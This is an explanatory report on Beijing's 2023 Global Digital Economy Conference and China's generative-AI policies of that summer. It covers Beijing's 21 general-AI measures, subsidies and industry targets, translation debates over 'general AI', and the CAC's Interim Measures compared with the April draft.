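# Beijing's 2023 Global Digital Economy Conference and China's Generative AI Policies of That Summer

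## The conference and China's large-model boom in early 2023

The Global Digital Economy Conference is a yearly event in Beijing where the city government, national ministries and technology companies present policies and products for industries that run on data and computing. The third conference took place in the first week of July 2023, while Chinese companies were hurrying to release competitors to ChatGPT and the government was still writing the rules for them. On 30 May, the city had released 21 measures to promote "general AI", meaning AI that can do many kinds of tasks. On 13 July, six days after the conference closed, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other bodies published rules for AI services that generate text, images and other content for the public. The CAC, the national internet regulator, was also one of the conference's hosts.

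### Hosts and programme

The other hosts were the city government, the China Association for Science and Technology, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, according to Xinhua's *Participants see great opportunities in digital economy at conference in Beijing* (2023). Peking University's *Thematic forum of Global Digital Economy Conference 2023* (2023) reports that the State Council, China's cabinet, had approved the event. In 2021 Beijing had set itself the goal of becoming a "global benchmark city" for the digital economy. The city's economy bureau put its digital economy at 1.7 trillion yuan in 2022, or 41.6 percent of the city's GDP, up from 35.2 percent in 2015. By 2025, the National Data Administration, Xinhua and the United Nations Development Programme had replaced the two ministries and the association as hosts alongside the city and the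 CAC, according to Beijing Daily's *Yin Yong Presides over the Opening Ceremony* (2025).

The organisers called the programme "1+6+6+N", meaning an opening ceremony and main forum, six summit forums, six special activities and an open-ended number of thematic forums. Beijing E-Town's *Global Digital Economy Conference 2023 to Open in July* (2023) lists the subjects of the summit forums as artificial intelligence, open-source technology, digital security, "Internet 3.0" (largely the metaverse and digital humans), "data elements" (data as an economic input, like land or labour) and a "digital bridge across the Himalayas". The special activities included an exhibition and a digital music concert, and the thematic forums covered subjects from smart cities to traditional Chinese medicine. Singapore was the guest country of honour, and Singapore and Lhasa each had their own venue.

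News reports differ on how long the conference lasted. Xinhua called it a three-day event and China Daily's *2023 Global Digital Economy Conference kicks off* (2023) a four-day one, probably because only one of them counted the first night. The opening ceremony was on the evening of 4 July and the main forum on 5 July, and the conference closed on 7 July. Neither count includes the AI forum, which met on 2 July, two days before the official opening. JW Insights, a trade news firm, helped to organise the forum. Kate Yuan (2023), in *AI experts and corporate CEOs share their latest insights and progress*, reported more than 3 million online viewers, but she was writing for JW Insights.

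Yin Li, Beijing's party secretary and a member of the Politburo, the group of 24 officials near the top of the Communist Party, gave the opening address on 4 July. Zhuang Rongwen, director of the CAC, also spoke. According to the summary in Beijing Daily's *Yin Li Delivers Opening Address at Global Digital Economy Conference 2023* (2023), Yin promised original research, more computing capacity, closer ties between digital firms and the rest of the economy, smart-city services and a role for Beijing in writing international digital rules. Zhuang called for innovation, growth in the core digital industries, technology that benefits more people, greener infrastructure and international cooperation.

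The summary of the two speeches mentions AI once, when Yin lists it among the industries the city wants to build up, and includes nothing from either man about its risks. This is weak evidence of what they thought, because official summaries of such speeches are short and formulaic, and Zhuang's agency had released draft rules on generative AI for comment in April. The summary does show what the city's own newspaper considered worth reporting.

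Speakers in other parts of the programme did discuss risk. At the AI forum, Zhu Jun, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, talked about the security risks of large models. At the digital security forum, Li Junhua, who heads the United Nations' Department of Economic and Social Affairs, warned of misinformation, hate speech, cybercrime and the militarisation of cyberspace. He attributed these to the misuse of digital tools in general, according to the United Nations' text of his speech, *Keynote Speech 2023 Global Digital Economy Conference* (2023). In that text, he mentions AI mainly as one of several technologies that could help with development goals, and briefly as a subject of UN work on ethics.

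Beijing and 18 partner cities, among them Abu Dhabi, Busan, London and San Francisco, released a cooperation initiative at the ceremony. Beijing Municipal Government's *Annual Global Digital Economy Conference Kicks off in Beijing* (2023) lists six aims, none of them specific to AI. They cover exchanges between cities, open markets, innovation, urban digital transformation, green development and inclusive cooperation.

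The exhibition brought together 110 firms on 11,000 square metres. Peng (2023), in *数实融合深化 新业态持续涌现*, found AI on many of the stands. Baidu had a system that predicts residents' water use and adjusts pipe pressure, and Kunlun Tech was showing models that generate music, text and code. The cybersecurity company QiAnXin had built a miniature oil field to show what hackers could do to one. A manager from the Beijing Super Cloud Computing Center told Peng that it had 10,000 graphics processors (the chips that do most AI work) online and expected to have 20,700 by 2024.

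### The response to ChatGPT

Large models (大模型) drove the demand for those processors. These are neural networks with very many parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Developers train them on broad data and then adapt them to many tasks. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI launched in November 2022, runs on one. People in China had no official access to it, which left the market open to Chinese companies. By the end of April 2023, according to South China Morning Post's *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks*, Baidu, Alibaba, NetEase and SenseTime had all launched similar services. Tsinghua AIR's *2023夏季达沃斯|张亚勤:AI时代要给创业者、科研人员、企业更多信心* (2023) reports that Zhang Yaqin, who heads an AI research institute at Tsinghua, told a World Economic Forum meeting in Tianjin in late June that nearly a hundred new generative AI companies had appeared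 in about six months.

The Chinese press called the rush the "war of a hundred models" (百模大战). Xinmin Evening News' *百模大战”抢滩智慧未来* (2023) used the phrase on 3 July to introduce Shanghai's World Artificial Intelligence Conference, which ran from 6 to 8 July, overlapping with the Beijing conference. Finet (2023) reported that more than 30 large models were due to be shown in Shanghai. Cities as well as companies were competing for the industry.

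Some Chinese researchers thought much of the effort was wasted. Song-Chun Zhu, dean of Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, argued in an interview with Yuan Yuan (*Song-Chun Zhu*, 2025) that investors had driven competitors into the same field, where they quickly put out imitations and achieved no core breakthroughs. Zhu promotes a rival approach that relies on much less data, so he is not a neutral judge. But officials that summer commonly treated the number of models as a measure of progress, and his complaint is a useful check on that habit.

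On 13 February 2023, Beijing's Bureau of Economy and Information Technology published a white paper pledging to support leading companies in building products that could match ChatGPT. The support would also cover an open-source framework and applications, according to Caixin's *Beijing Government Pledges Support for Homegrown Answer to ChatGPT* (2023).

The national leadership addressed AI ten weeks later, in one sentence of the official readout from a regular Politburo meeting on the economy on 28 April. The sentence called for attaching importance to developing general AI, creating an ecosystem for innovation, and attaching importance to preventing risks. Heide, in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, identifies this as the first time a Politburo readout had promoted general AI.

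The English versions of the last part could leave readers with different impressions. It is "ward off risks" in Xinhua's *Chinese leadership analyzes economic situation, work* (2023), and "remaining on high alert against risks" in the fuller text of Xinhua's *Xi presides over meeting on economic work* (2023). The Chinese is calmer than the second version. It uses the same verb (重视, "attach importance to") for the technology and for the risks, and it names no specific risk. The sentence comes between passages on electric cars and power grids and on consumer demand, in a document that also includes an instruction to "prevent and defuse risks" in small banks, insurers and trusts. The wording is so routine that it is hard to read alarm about AI into it. Officials could take it as permission to promote the technology and to regulate it, and within three months Beijing had done the first and the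 CAC the second.

### Two translations of one term

How much the Politburo had endorsed depends on the translation of 通用人工智能, the term behind "general AI". Xinhua's English versions use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which usually means AI that can learn any intellectual task a human can. The other common translation is "general-purpose AI", which means a system that handles many kinds of task rather than only recognising faces or playing Go. ChatGPT was arguably already general-purpose AI but fell well short of AGI. If the Politburo meant AGI, China's leaders were aiming for machines with human-level abilities, and the risks to be prevented might include losing control of them. If it meant general-purpose AI, they had noticed chatbots and wanted a domestic industry, and the risks were more likely to be the ones that Chinese internet regulators already dealt with.

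Specialists disagree about how to translate the Chinese term, even within Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET's translators prefer "general purpose AI", which CSET also uses in its translation of the title of Beijing's 21 measures. Their note to the interview with Zhu says that Chinese writers usually mean a broadly capable AI rather than one that resembles human cognition. Two CSET analysts, William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, take the opposite view in an interview with Kuo in *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence Myths and Misinformation*. They say that their team has studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI and finds that writers use the Chinese and English terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese. They also note that the researcher Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term for the same concept that his colleague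 Ben Goertzel was popularising as AGI.

That is good evidence about the words but weaker evidence about intentions, because people can use "AGI" loosely in either language. State newspapers tried to explain what the Politburo meant, and their explanations support both readings. Heide notes that *Economic Daily* defined the term as a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", which leans towards AGI. A couple of months after the meeting, an article in *People's Daily* contrasted general AI with specialised AI and said general AI was still at an early stage. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents the dispute as a debate between a believer and a sceptic. It treats the *People's Daily* article as a clarification from higher up and judges the sceptic's case the stronger.

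The local plans that followed the meeting also give mixed evidence. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025) identifies Beijing's measures as the first systematic local policy to treat AGI as achievable, and cites their support for brain-inspired and embodied systems as new paths to it. ChinaTalk's sceptic replies that the applications in such plans are fairly ordinary, such as healthcare, government services and autonomous driving. The modest reading seems safer for 2023, because much of Jamestown's case rests on events of 2025, including the release of the DeepSeek R1 model and a national "AI+" plan, which are weak evidence of what the Politburo meant two years earlier. The debate continues over China's five-year plan of March 2026, which includes half a sentence on exploring paths to 通用人工智能. The online post *China declares AGI development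 to be a part of 5-year plan* takes the term in the stronger sense.

### How many models

The most careful count of Chinese large models that spring came from the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China and a research centre of the Ministry of Science and Technology, which worked with other institutes and used public information. They presented it on 28 May at the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in Beijing (Gu, 2023, *人工智能大模型蓬勃发展*). They found 79 models with more than one billion parameters. Of these, 38 came from Beijing and 20 from Guangdong (Cheng, 2023, *China making headway in large-scale AI models*). Zhang's *Beijing, Guangdong Lead China's R&D of Large Language Models, Report Shows* (2023) gives Beijing only 28, which looks like a slip, since the Beijing Municipal Government's *Practical Applications of Large AI Models Launched in Beijing* (2023) also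 gives 38 and calls it nearly half.

Five weeks later, at the AI forum, Jiang Guangzhi, the head of the city's economy bureau, gave the total as "over 80". Kate Yuan and Finet both report him saying that about half were in Beijing, while *Foundation models expected to lead the new industrial revolution* (Yang, 2023) reports "over half". Ben Jiang's *Beijing now home to half of China-developed AI models* attributes the figures of 40 out of around 80 to Jiang Guangzhi. "About half" is therefore the best supported, and it agrees with the ministry's 38 out of 79 (48 percent).

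These totals measure activity more than strength. One billion parameters was a low threshold by 2023, since OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. University research models counted the same as Baidu's commercial ones, and about half of the models on the list were open source. Zhao Zhiyun, who led the ministry's study, said that China and the United States together accounted for more than 80 percent of the world's large models, and that China still had to catch up with the United States.

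Later counts were much higher. By July 2025 Chinese developers had released 1,509 of the world's 3,755 large models, according to China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025). Beijing's share seems to have shrunk as other regions began releasing models. In January 2026 the city had just over 200 models on the national register, which Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) puts at 30 percent of the country's total. However, that figure counts registered models rather than released ones, and registration did not yet exist in this form when Jiang spoke.

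### Timeline, April to August 2023

- 11 April: the CAC publishes draft rules for generative AI services and invites comments.
- 28 April: the Politburo calls for attention to general AI, innovation and risk prevention.
- 28 May: the Science and Technology Ministry's researchers present their count of 79 large models.
- 30 May: Beijing releases its 21 measures to promote general AI.
- 2 July: the conference's AI forum meets.
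- 4 July: the conference opens in the evening.
- 7 July: the conference closes.
- 13 July: the CAC and six other bodies publish the final rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services.
- 15 August: the Interim Measures take effect.

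## The case for fast public support: Beijing's general AI measures and the AI forum

Beijing released its 21 measures on general AI (the Beijing Measures) at the end of the Zhongguancun Forum and also announced an implementation plan for 2023 to 2025, according to China Daily's *Beijing to establish AI innovation hub by 2025* (2023). The plan set targets for the whole AI industry. China Justice Observer's *Beijing Promotes Artificial Intelligence Development* (2023) dates the Beijing Measures to 23 May, probably because the city signed the document a week before releasing it.

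Officials based their case on shortages of compute and training data. Large models need compute, meaning the processing power of specialised chips, and large amounts of good data. Heide, who read the city's documents in Chinese, notes that one describes compute needs as "urgent" (紧迫), and that officials saw the supply of high-quality data as a second constraint. He thought US-led export controls on advanced chips had probably worsened the compute shortage. The city also planned to draw on compute in neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei, which he took as a possible sign that Beijing companies were already struggling to find enough.

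The design of Beijing's policies suggests that the city stepped in because no single firm had everything it needed. Cloud companies owned the chips, public bodies and publishers held much of the best Chinese text, and many of the researchers worked at universities and start-ups. A shortage alone does not justify public money, since companies can buy more chips when they expect a profit. Sharing data also avoids waste, because a clean, labelled dataset is expensive to make but cheap to copy, and firms that each build their own pay for the same work.

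Officials also thought Beijing was the best place to spend the money. Yang reported that Jiang Guangzhi of the economy bureau said at the AI forum that Beijing had the country's most concentrated talent and strongest research. His bureau's February 2023 white paper reported more than 40,000 core AI specialists in the city, 60 percent of the national total, according to Huanqiu's *北京加快建设人工智能创新策源地* (2023).

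The city was less confident in its implementation plan. The Beijing Municipal Government's *北京市加快建设具有全球影响力的人工智能创新策源地实施方案（2023-2025年）* listed a shortage of top talent among the city's main problems, along with weak original innovation, dependence on others for some core technologies, and scattered commercial uses. Both descriptions can be true, because the white paper compared Beijing with the rest of China, while the plan aimed to put the city among the best in the world.

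### What the Beijing Measures offered

Sixteen of the 21 measures deal with supplying the technology or putting it to use, and the other five concern testing and supervision. The English text from the Beijing Municipal Government is condensed, and Heide's reading of the Chinese text adds some detail.

The first three measures concern compute. Under measure 1, the city works with cloud providers to offer developers compute that the providers already own. This was the quickest option because the chips were already running. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Beijing to provide computing resources to AI firms* describes an earlier draft as including state-funded compute for companies, and Heide expected large-model teams based in the city to get priority. Measure 2 adds capacity through new projects, including the Beijing AI Public Computing Power Center and the Beijing Digital Economy Computing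 Power Center. Measure 3 sets up one platform to manage compute across several clouds and several types of chip, with better optical links between clusters. Without such a platform, a developer could have access to three partly idle clusters and still be unable to train one model across them.

Measures 4 to 6 concern data. The city promised basic training datasets and Chinese text collections for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, and encouraged firms to trade data through licensed exchanges. Measure 5 creates "data training bases", where data owners and model developers can try out commercial partnerships. Measure 6 creates a crowdsourcing platform where professionals label data in fine detail, with incentives for taking part. Expert labelling matters most in specialised fields. For example, a model that reads X-rays needs labels from radiologists. Measure 8 supports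 software for this work, including tools to clean, classify and label data and review its content.

The other measures on model technology are 7, 10 and 11. Measure 7 supports open-source development and research on reasoning and more efficient training, including ways to split one training run across many chips. Measure 10 supports software for AI chips, including compilers, which turn a program into instructions for a particular chip. Developers needed this software because they had written most of their code for chips made by the American company Nvidia and could not easily move it to Chinese ones. Beijing Municipal Government's *Implementation Plan for Accelerating Development of a Globally Influential Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2023) also includes the development of domestic chips. Measure 11 supports basic theory and alternatives to large models, such as robots that learn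 through a body and systems modelled on the brain.

Measures 12 to 17 cover applications in government services, medicine, scientific research, finance, autonomous driving and city management. They mostly help companies find customers. The city runs government offices and manages roads, so it can offer developers real problems and data. In finance, officials planned to use an "open competition" system, in which an institution publishes a problem and picks the best team to solve it. In autonomous driving, they promised to help firms share driving data.

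None of the 21 measures has a budget or a deadline in the English version, which makes it hard to check whether the city delivered them. In July 2024 the city published a more specific follow-up plan on applications. According to Wang (2026) in *China City News*, its goals for the end of 2025 included three to five advanced base models, 100 industry models and 1,000 successful uses. *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote "AI+" (2024-2025)*, CSET's translation of the plan, includes uses ranging from robotics and health care to Party propaganda and censorship.

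### The partnership plan and the forum's launches

The economy bureau and two other agencies launched the partnership plan in May 2023 with 39 members, according to South China Morning Post's *Beijing enlists Chinese Big Tech firms Alibaba, Baidu to boost AI models*. The plan matches suppliers of compute, data, models, applications and investment. Alibaba Cloud was one of two compute partners, and Heide identifies the other as the Beijing Super Cloud Computing Center. Baidu, Alibaba and the cybersecurity firm 360 joined as large-model partners, and nine organisations joined as data partners. Other companies could apply or be invited to join. The agencies wanted members to put more than ten commercial applications into use each year.

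At the AI forum on 2 July, the city added a second batch of 63 companies. Yuan (2023), in *Beijing municipal government departments have taken the lead*, names Baidu as one of them, although it was already in the first batch. Baidu may have taken on a second role, so adding the first batch's 39 companies to these 63 could count some companies twice.

Yuan also reports that ten organisations released 18 training datasets totalling more than 500 terabytes. One came from *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, and another contained national laws and regulations. Partners signed agreements for ten projects to bring large models into traditional businesses. The city's government services administration presented what it called the country's first large model for government services, which answers questions and searches for information about official procedures. The datasets match measure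 4 and the government model matches measure 12. Both appeared within five weeks of the Beijing Measures, which suggests that much of the work had started before the measures came out.

Yuan describes a "Beijing AIGC Industry Innovation Partnership" (AIGC is short for AI-generated content) as a new programme announced at the forum. This is probably the partnership plan from May, with its name loosely translated, because the two names are almost identical and the programme was already admitting its second batch of members.

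Much of the record of the forum comes from its co-organiser JW Insights, which had a direct interest in the launches because its model JiweiGPT was one of the ten signed projects. The numbers of datasets and members are easy to believe, since the city had reason to publish both, but claims that something was the first of its kind call for more caution.

The Beijing Academy of Science and Technology (BJAST) reports that it signed an agreement to trade a dataset for training large models at the conference's data elements forum on 5 July. The other signatories were the Beijing International Big Data Exchange and an institute that BJAST's English page calls "KLCII", probably the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. BJAST gave no price for the sale. The agreement shows that the exchange route in measure 4 could work between public research bodies, but it is little evidence of a commercial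 market. BJAST also received certificates registering seven of its own datasets as assets, on subjects from urban flooding to small-molecule drugs. The launches at the Internet 3.0 forum on 6 July, listed in the Beijing Municipal Government's *Internet 3.0 Summit Forum of 2023 Global Digital Economy Conference Launched* (2023), had little to do with general AI.

### What the industry speakers wanted

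Zhou Hongyi, the founder of 360, told the AI forum that large models would specialise in particular tasks and that the real opportunity lay in selling to businesses. China Daily's *Quotable quotes at the 2023 Global Digital Economy Conference* (2023) records his prediction that a "dance of 10,000 models" would replace the war of a hundred. He thought office work was the best place to start, including customer service and searching a company's own documents. If he was right, the measures on data and applications mattered more than those on giant computing centres, because a small specialised model needs less compute and more knowledge of its field. His own firm sold to businesses, so it had a commercial interest in this forecast.

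Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, presented the company's new ChatGLM2 models. Their predecessor, ChatGLM-6B, came out of work with Tsinghua University. The science ministry's May report named it one of the three most influential Chinese open-source models, according to *Beijing, Shanghai, and Shenzhen Bring Out Policies to Support AI Sector* (Jin, 2023). Zhipu had achieved that before the Beijing Measures existed.

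Zhou Mingyao of Huawei described a "self-controllable" computing platform, which in Chinese policy language means one that does not depend on foreign suppliers. Huawei, which makes Ascend AI chips, had already founded an Ascend computing centre in February 2023 with Beijing's Mentougou district government and the ZGC Group, according to Eurasia Magazine's *First AI computing centre launched in Beijing* (2023).

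Yuan reported that other speakers included managers from Alibaba and China Telecom, and Li Aijun, a legal scholar who discussed the use of training data. Chen Shangyi, of the city's AI industry alliance, said that large language models had already matched or passed humans in many tasks. Most of the programme consisted of companies that could gain from public support, so their agreement with the city's priorities is weak evidence that those priorities were right, though the companies did know what they lacked.

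### The support open to one developer

Zhipu is a useful example of how the tools fit together. A company like it could seek the support described below, though this does not show that Zhipu received any.

In the summer of 2023, such a company could apply to join the partnership plan as a large-model partner. As a member, it would meet the two compute partners and the data partners. It could train on the new datasets, use publicly supported software tools, and look for its first customers among government offices, hospitals and banks. The city also offered guidance on the official checks the company had to pass before serving the public.

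Officials in Zhongguancun Science City, the Haidian technology district where many of Beijing's AI firms work, later proposed up to 300 million yuan a year in compute subsidies in their draft *中关村科学城加快建设具有全球影响力人工智能产业高地的若干措施*. A large-model company that used Chinese-made compute could recover up to half of its bill, with a normal limit of 20 million yuan a year that officials could raise for a major project. Under the normal limit, a company with a bill of 100 million yuan would recover at most a fifth of it, and the budget would cover 15 companies receiving the maximum.

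The subsidy lowers developers' costs, and its condition about Chinese-made compute also steers them towards domestic chips. If those chips are slower or harder to program, part of the money only makes up for that disadvantage.

Other vouchers are for companies that use models. In a draft, officials in Beijing's sub-centre, in the east of the city, proposed compute vouchers worth up to 30 percent of a rental contract. The limit was 500,000 yuan per company per year, which a contract of about 1.7 million yuan would reach. These vouchers would help Zhipu's customers more than its own training. The officials also proposed up to 1 million yuan for a company that registered a generative AI service with the CAC and put it to good use, so a firm could earn public money by completing a regulatory step.

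### Hype and waste

Critics say this kind of support encourages companies to follow fashion. Tan Tieniu, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, warned in the Party journal *Qiushi* in 2019 that Chinese AI risked overheating and forming a bubble. Song-Chun Zhu later made a similar complaint about quick imitations. When cities count models and compete with one another, a company can win attention and subsidies with a model that nobody needs.

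The city could reply that much of its effort went into datasets, computing centres and software tools, which outlast any one model. If half of Beijing's model companies failed, the rest could still use them. Officials could also point to measure 11, which supports alternatives to large models, and to the six fields of application, which test demand for the product.

This reply is better for data than for compute, because chips lose value quickly and a computing centre that few developers use is a costly mistake. The city came to see its computing centres as too scattered. Beijing's computing plan for 2024 to 2027 proposed consolidating them into large clusters, according to China Policy's *Beijing is stepping up AI hub ambitions*.

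However, there is little sign that Beijing had too much compute overall. Beijing Municipal Government (2025) still called effective compute a "critical scarce resource" nearly two years after the Beijing Measures. The city's *北京市人工智能大模型行业应用分析报告*, an analysis of how industries were using large models, lists rising demand for compute as the first obstacle, ahead of made-up answers and applications that were usable but not yet good. Public support had therefore not removed the shortage that justified it, although demand had grown enormously.

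### Results against the 2025 target

The clearest results are in the computing capacity the city set out to build. It completed the Digital Economy Computing Power Center by February 2025, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Construction of Beijing Digital Economy Computing Power Center Completed* (2025). The center can perform at least 1,000 petaflops, or a billion billion calculations per second. The city added 30,000 petaflops of AI compute in the first three quarters of 2026, according to Beijing News' *GDP增5.2%背后 北京做了哪些事？* (2026).

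Beijing's main economic target was a core AI industry worth 300 billion yuan by 2025, growing more than 10 percent a year, as Global Times' *AI industry scale in Beijing expected to reach 300b yuan by 2025* (2023) reported. Beijing met the target early. In December 2024 the city expected to pass 300 billion yuan that year, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Core Output Value of Beijing's AI Industry to Surpass CNY 300 Billion* (2024), and six months later its *Beijing Developed into "Top AI City"* (2025) put the 2024 figure at nearly 350 billion. The city's white paper of late 2025 forecast more than 450 billion for that year, as China Daily (2025) reported, and Beijing Daily's *北京AI核心产业规模超4500亿元 AI创新大赛启动* (2026) repeated that figure in July 2026.

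The target was easy to beat. Growth of exactly 10 percent a year to 300 billion yuan in 2025 implies a starting point of about 225 billion in 2022. China's core AI industry grew by 18 percent in 2022, to 508 billion yuan, according to Jin. At that national rate, Beijing's industry would have reached about 370 billion by 2025 with no new policy. The actual figure is higher still, but ChatGPT also created demand for AI everywhere during those years.

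A fairer test is to compare Beijing's growth with the rest of the country's, and on the published figures Beijing grew more slowly. Its core AI industry grew by a little under 30 percent from 2024 to 2025, while the national industry grew by 40 percent, to more than 1.2 trillion yuan, according to China Daily's *AI industry surpasses 1.2t yuan in '25* (2026). Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026) gave the same total in December 2026. Beijing's share of the 2025 total comes to about 37 percent, whereas the city had claimed half of the national total for 2024.

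Part of that fall may come from the way officials count. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Industry Ranks First in Five Aspects Nationwide* (2023) put the city's share of China's AI companies at 29 percent in October 2022, but the city claimed half in 2024. A rise that large in two years looks more like a change in how officials define an AI company than the result of companies moving to Beijing.

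Beijing has kept its lead on other measures. It had 19 of China's 50 most valuable AI companies in January 2026, including Zhipu and Moonshot, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Leads in China's Top 50 AI Companies List* (2026). Sun and Zhang (2026) reported in October, in *北京：319款大模型完成备案，AI推动多行业较快增长*, that the city also produced more than half of China's tokens, the small units of text and other data that models process. But Beijing was already ahead before May 2023, so its current position cannot show how much the policy contributed.

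Comparing Beijing with Shanghai or Shenzhen cannot settle the matter either, because both cities ran similar policies. In June 2023, Jin reported that Shanghai was subsidising interest on loans for AI projects and that Shenzhen was planning more compute and data. Shanghai issued its own large-model measures that October, and in 2025 it offered 600 million yuan in compute vouchers covering up to 30 percent of rental costs, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025). The three cities' growth rates would look alike whether all of them gained from public support or none did. Better evidence would come from comparing companies that received subsidised compute with similar companies that applied but did not receive it.

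In January 2026 Beijing announced that it wanted its core AI industry to exceed 1 trillion yuan within two years, according to Wang. Reaching that from 450 billion yuan would take growth of nearly 50 percent a year, so this target will be harder to meet by following the national trend.

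## The case for rules before public release: the national Interim Measures

Beijing based its case for public support on what developers lacked, but the CAC was more concerned with what their products could do once the public was using them. It explained its reasons for writing the Interim Measures in a Q&A released with them in July 2023. It cited the Politburo's April sentence on general AI, innovation and risk, then said that generative AI had brought opportunities but also false information, misuse of personal information, data security problems and discrimination. The rules would also put existing laws on cybersecurity, data, privacy and scientific progress into practice.

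The CAC did not explain why most duties should begin when a company releases a service rather than when it trains the model. The reason may be that most of the harms on its list occur only when the public sees a model's output. For example, a false rumour generated in a popular app can mislead millions of people before anyone corrects it, but nobody is misled if it stays in a laboratory. This reasoning applies less well to privacy, because a developer can misuse personal data in training long before release. The Interim Measures address this by holding companies that serve the public responsible for how they trained their models as well as for what the models produce.

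The CAC already had rules of this kind. Since 2018 it had required security assessments of online services that could shape public opinion, such as blogs and chat services. Its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in 2022, and its rules on "deep synthesis", which includes deepfakes, took effect in January 2023. Kawashima (2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, argues that the CAC wrote the generative AI rules to fill a gap. ChatGPT came out in the same month the CAC adopted the deep synthesis rules, and it could do things those rules did not cover.

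### What providers must do

The rules apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China (Article 2). These "providers" include companies that let other software send requests to a model through a programmable interface (Article 22). The articles below follow the English translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

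**Content.** Providers and users must uphold the "Core Socialist Values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. They must not generate content the law prohibits, such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system, separatism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and harmful false information. Providers must also take steps against discrimination and respect other people's privacy and reputation (Article 4). Article 9 makes a provider responsible for output as the producer of online content. This is a heavier responsibility than a platform usually has for its users' posts, because the provider cannot attribute the output to another author.

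When training models, providers must use data and base models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal ground for using personal information (Article 7). If people label the data by hand, the provider must give them clear rules, train them, and check samples of their work (Article 8).

Providers must protect what users type and may not collect unnecessary personal information (Article 11). They must also guard against minors becoming addicted to the service (Article 10) and set up a channel for complaints (Article 15).

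Article 12 applies the labelling requirements of the deep synthesis rules to generated images and video. Those rules require a mark that does not disturb the user, and a conspicuous one where the content could confuse the public.

Under Article 14, a provider that finds illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model through further training or other measures, and report to the authorities. If a user is breaking the law, the provider must take action ranging from a warning to closing the account, keep records, and report the case.

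Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to undergo a security assessment, and their providers must file details of their algorithms with the regulator. Under Article 19, inspectors can ask any provider to explain its training data and algorithms.

Regulators punish violations of the Interim Measures under existing laws. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators can issue warnings, criticise the provider publicly and order corrections. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses to make the corrections or the case is serious (Article 21).

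### From the April draft to the final text

The CAC's draft of 11 April was much stricter than the final text. The table compares the two, using the translation of the draft in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023).

| Subject | April draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI products, and services to the public (Art. 2) | Services to the public only (Art. 2) |
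| Training data | Provider must ensure truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity (Art. 7) | Provider must take effective measures to improve them (Art. 7) |
| Accuracy of output | Output must be true and accurate (Art. 4) | Provider must take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability (Art. 4) |
| Security assessment | Every public service, before launch (Art. 6) | Services that could shape opinion or mobilise people (Art. 17) |
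| Real-name checks | Compulsory (Art. 9) | No mention |
| User profiling | Banned unless another law allows it (Art. 11) | No ban |
| Retraining after unlawful output | Within three months (Art. 15) | No deadline, but a duty to report (Art. 14) |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in serious cases that other laws do not cover (Art. 20) | No separate fine (Art. 21) |

The change on accuracy mattered most to developers. The draft said that generated content "shall be true and accurate", while the final text calls for effective measures to "increase the accuracy and reliability of generated content". Large models sometimes produce plausible but false text, so no company could have guaranteed compliance with the draft. Angela Huyue Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, describes the change as a move from strict compliance towards a negligence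 standard. A false answer is no longer a breach unless the provider took too little care.

The change in scope may be smaller than it looks in English, because the Chinese sentence in the draft can also mean that the rules cover research and development only when that work leads to a public service. The final text removed the ambiguity by adding a paragraph that exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public.

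Two of the deletions did not completely remove the duties involved. Kawashima notes that the Cybersecurity Law still requires network operators to collect users' real identities, so it is unclear whether chatbot companies can stop doing so. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), in *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released*, treat the removal of a detailed disclosure article as a relief for providers, but inspectors can still demand much of the same information under Article 19. The new reporting duty in Article 14 makes the final text stricter on that point.

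The CAC also added two articles on promoting the technology, which call for shared computing resources and public training data. Duan and colleagues cite Beijing's implementation plan as an example of a local government already doing this. The CAC had published the draft alone, but six other government bodies, including the ministries responsible for science and industry, also signed the final text.

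### Whether the conference influenced the rules

The conference's AI forum probably had little influence on the national rules, although they came out 11 days after it. According to the order at the top of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023), the CAC adopted the text at an internal meeting on 23 May, 40 days before the forum. The seven agencies' heads signed it on 10 July.

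The conference therefore cannot have shaped the text that the CAC adopted. The other six agencies still had to agree to it, and Angela Zhang thinks the final version was a compromise after intense negotiations. Some wording could have changed in June or early July, but no version from May is public and nothing links a later change to the conference.

The public consultation and the Politburo meeting better explain the softer text. The consultation closed on 10 May, 13 days before the CAC's meeting, and several changes match what critics had asked for. The Politburo's call to develop general AI came after the CAC had published its draft. Beijing was finishing its own measures at the same time and probably signed them on 23 May too. The city and the CAC were responding to the same signal from the leadership, and the conference took place after both had settled their policies.

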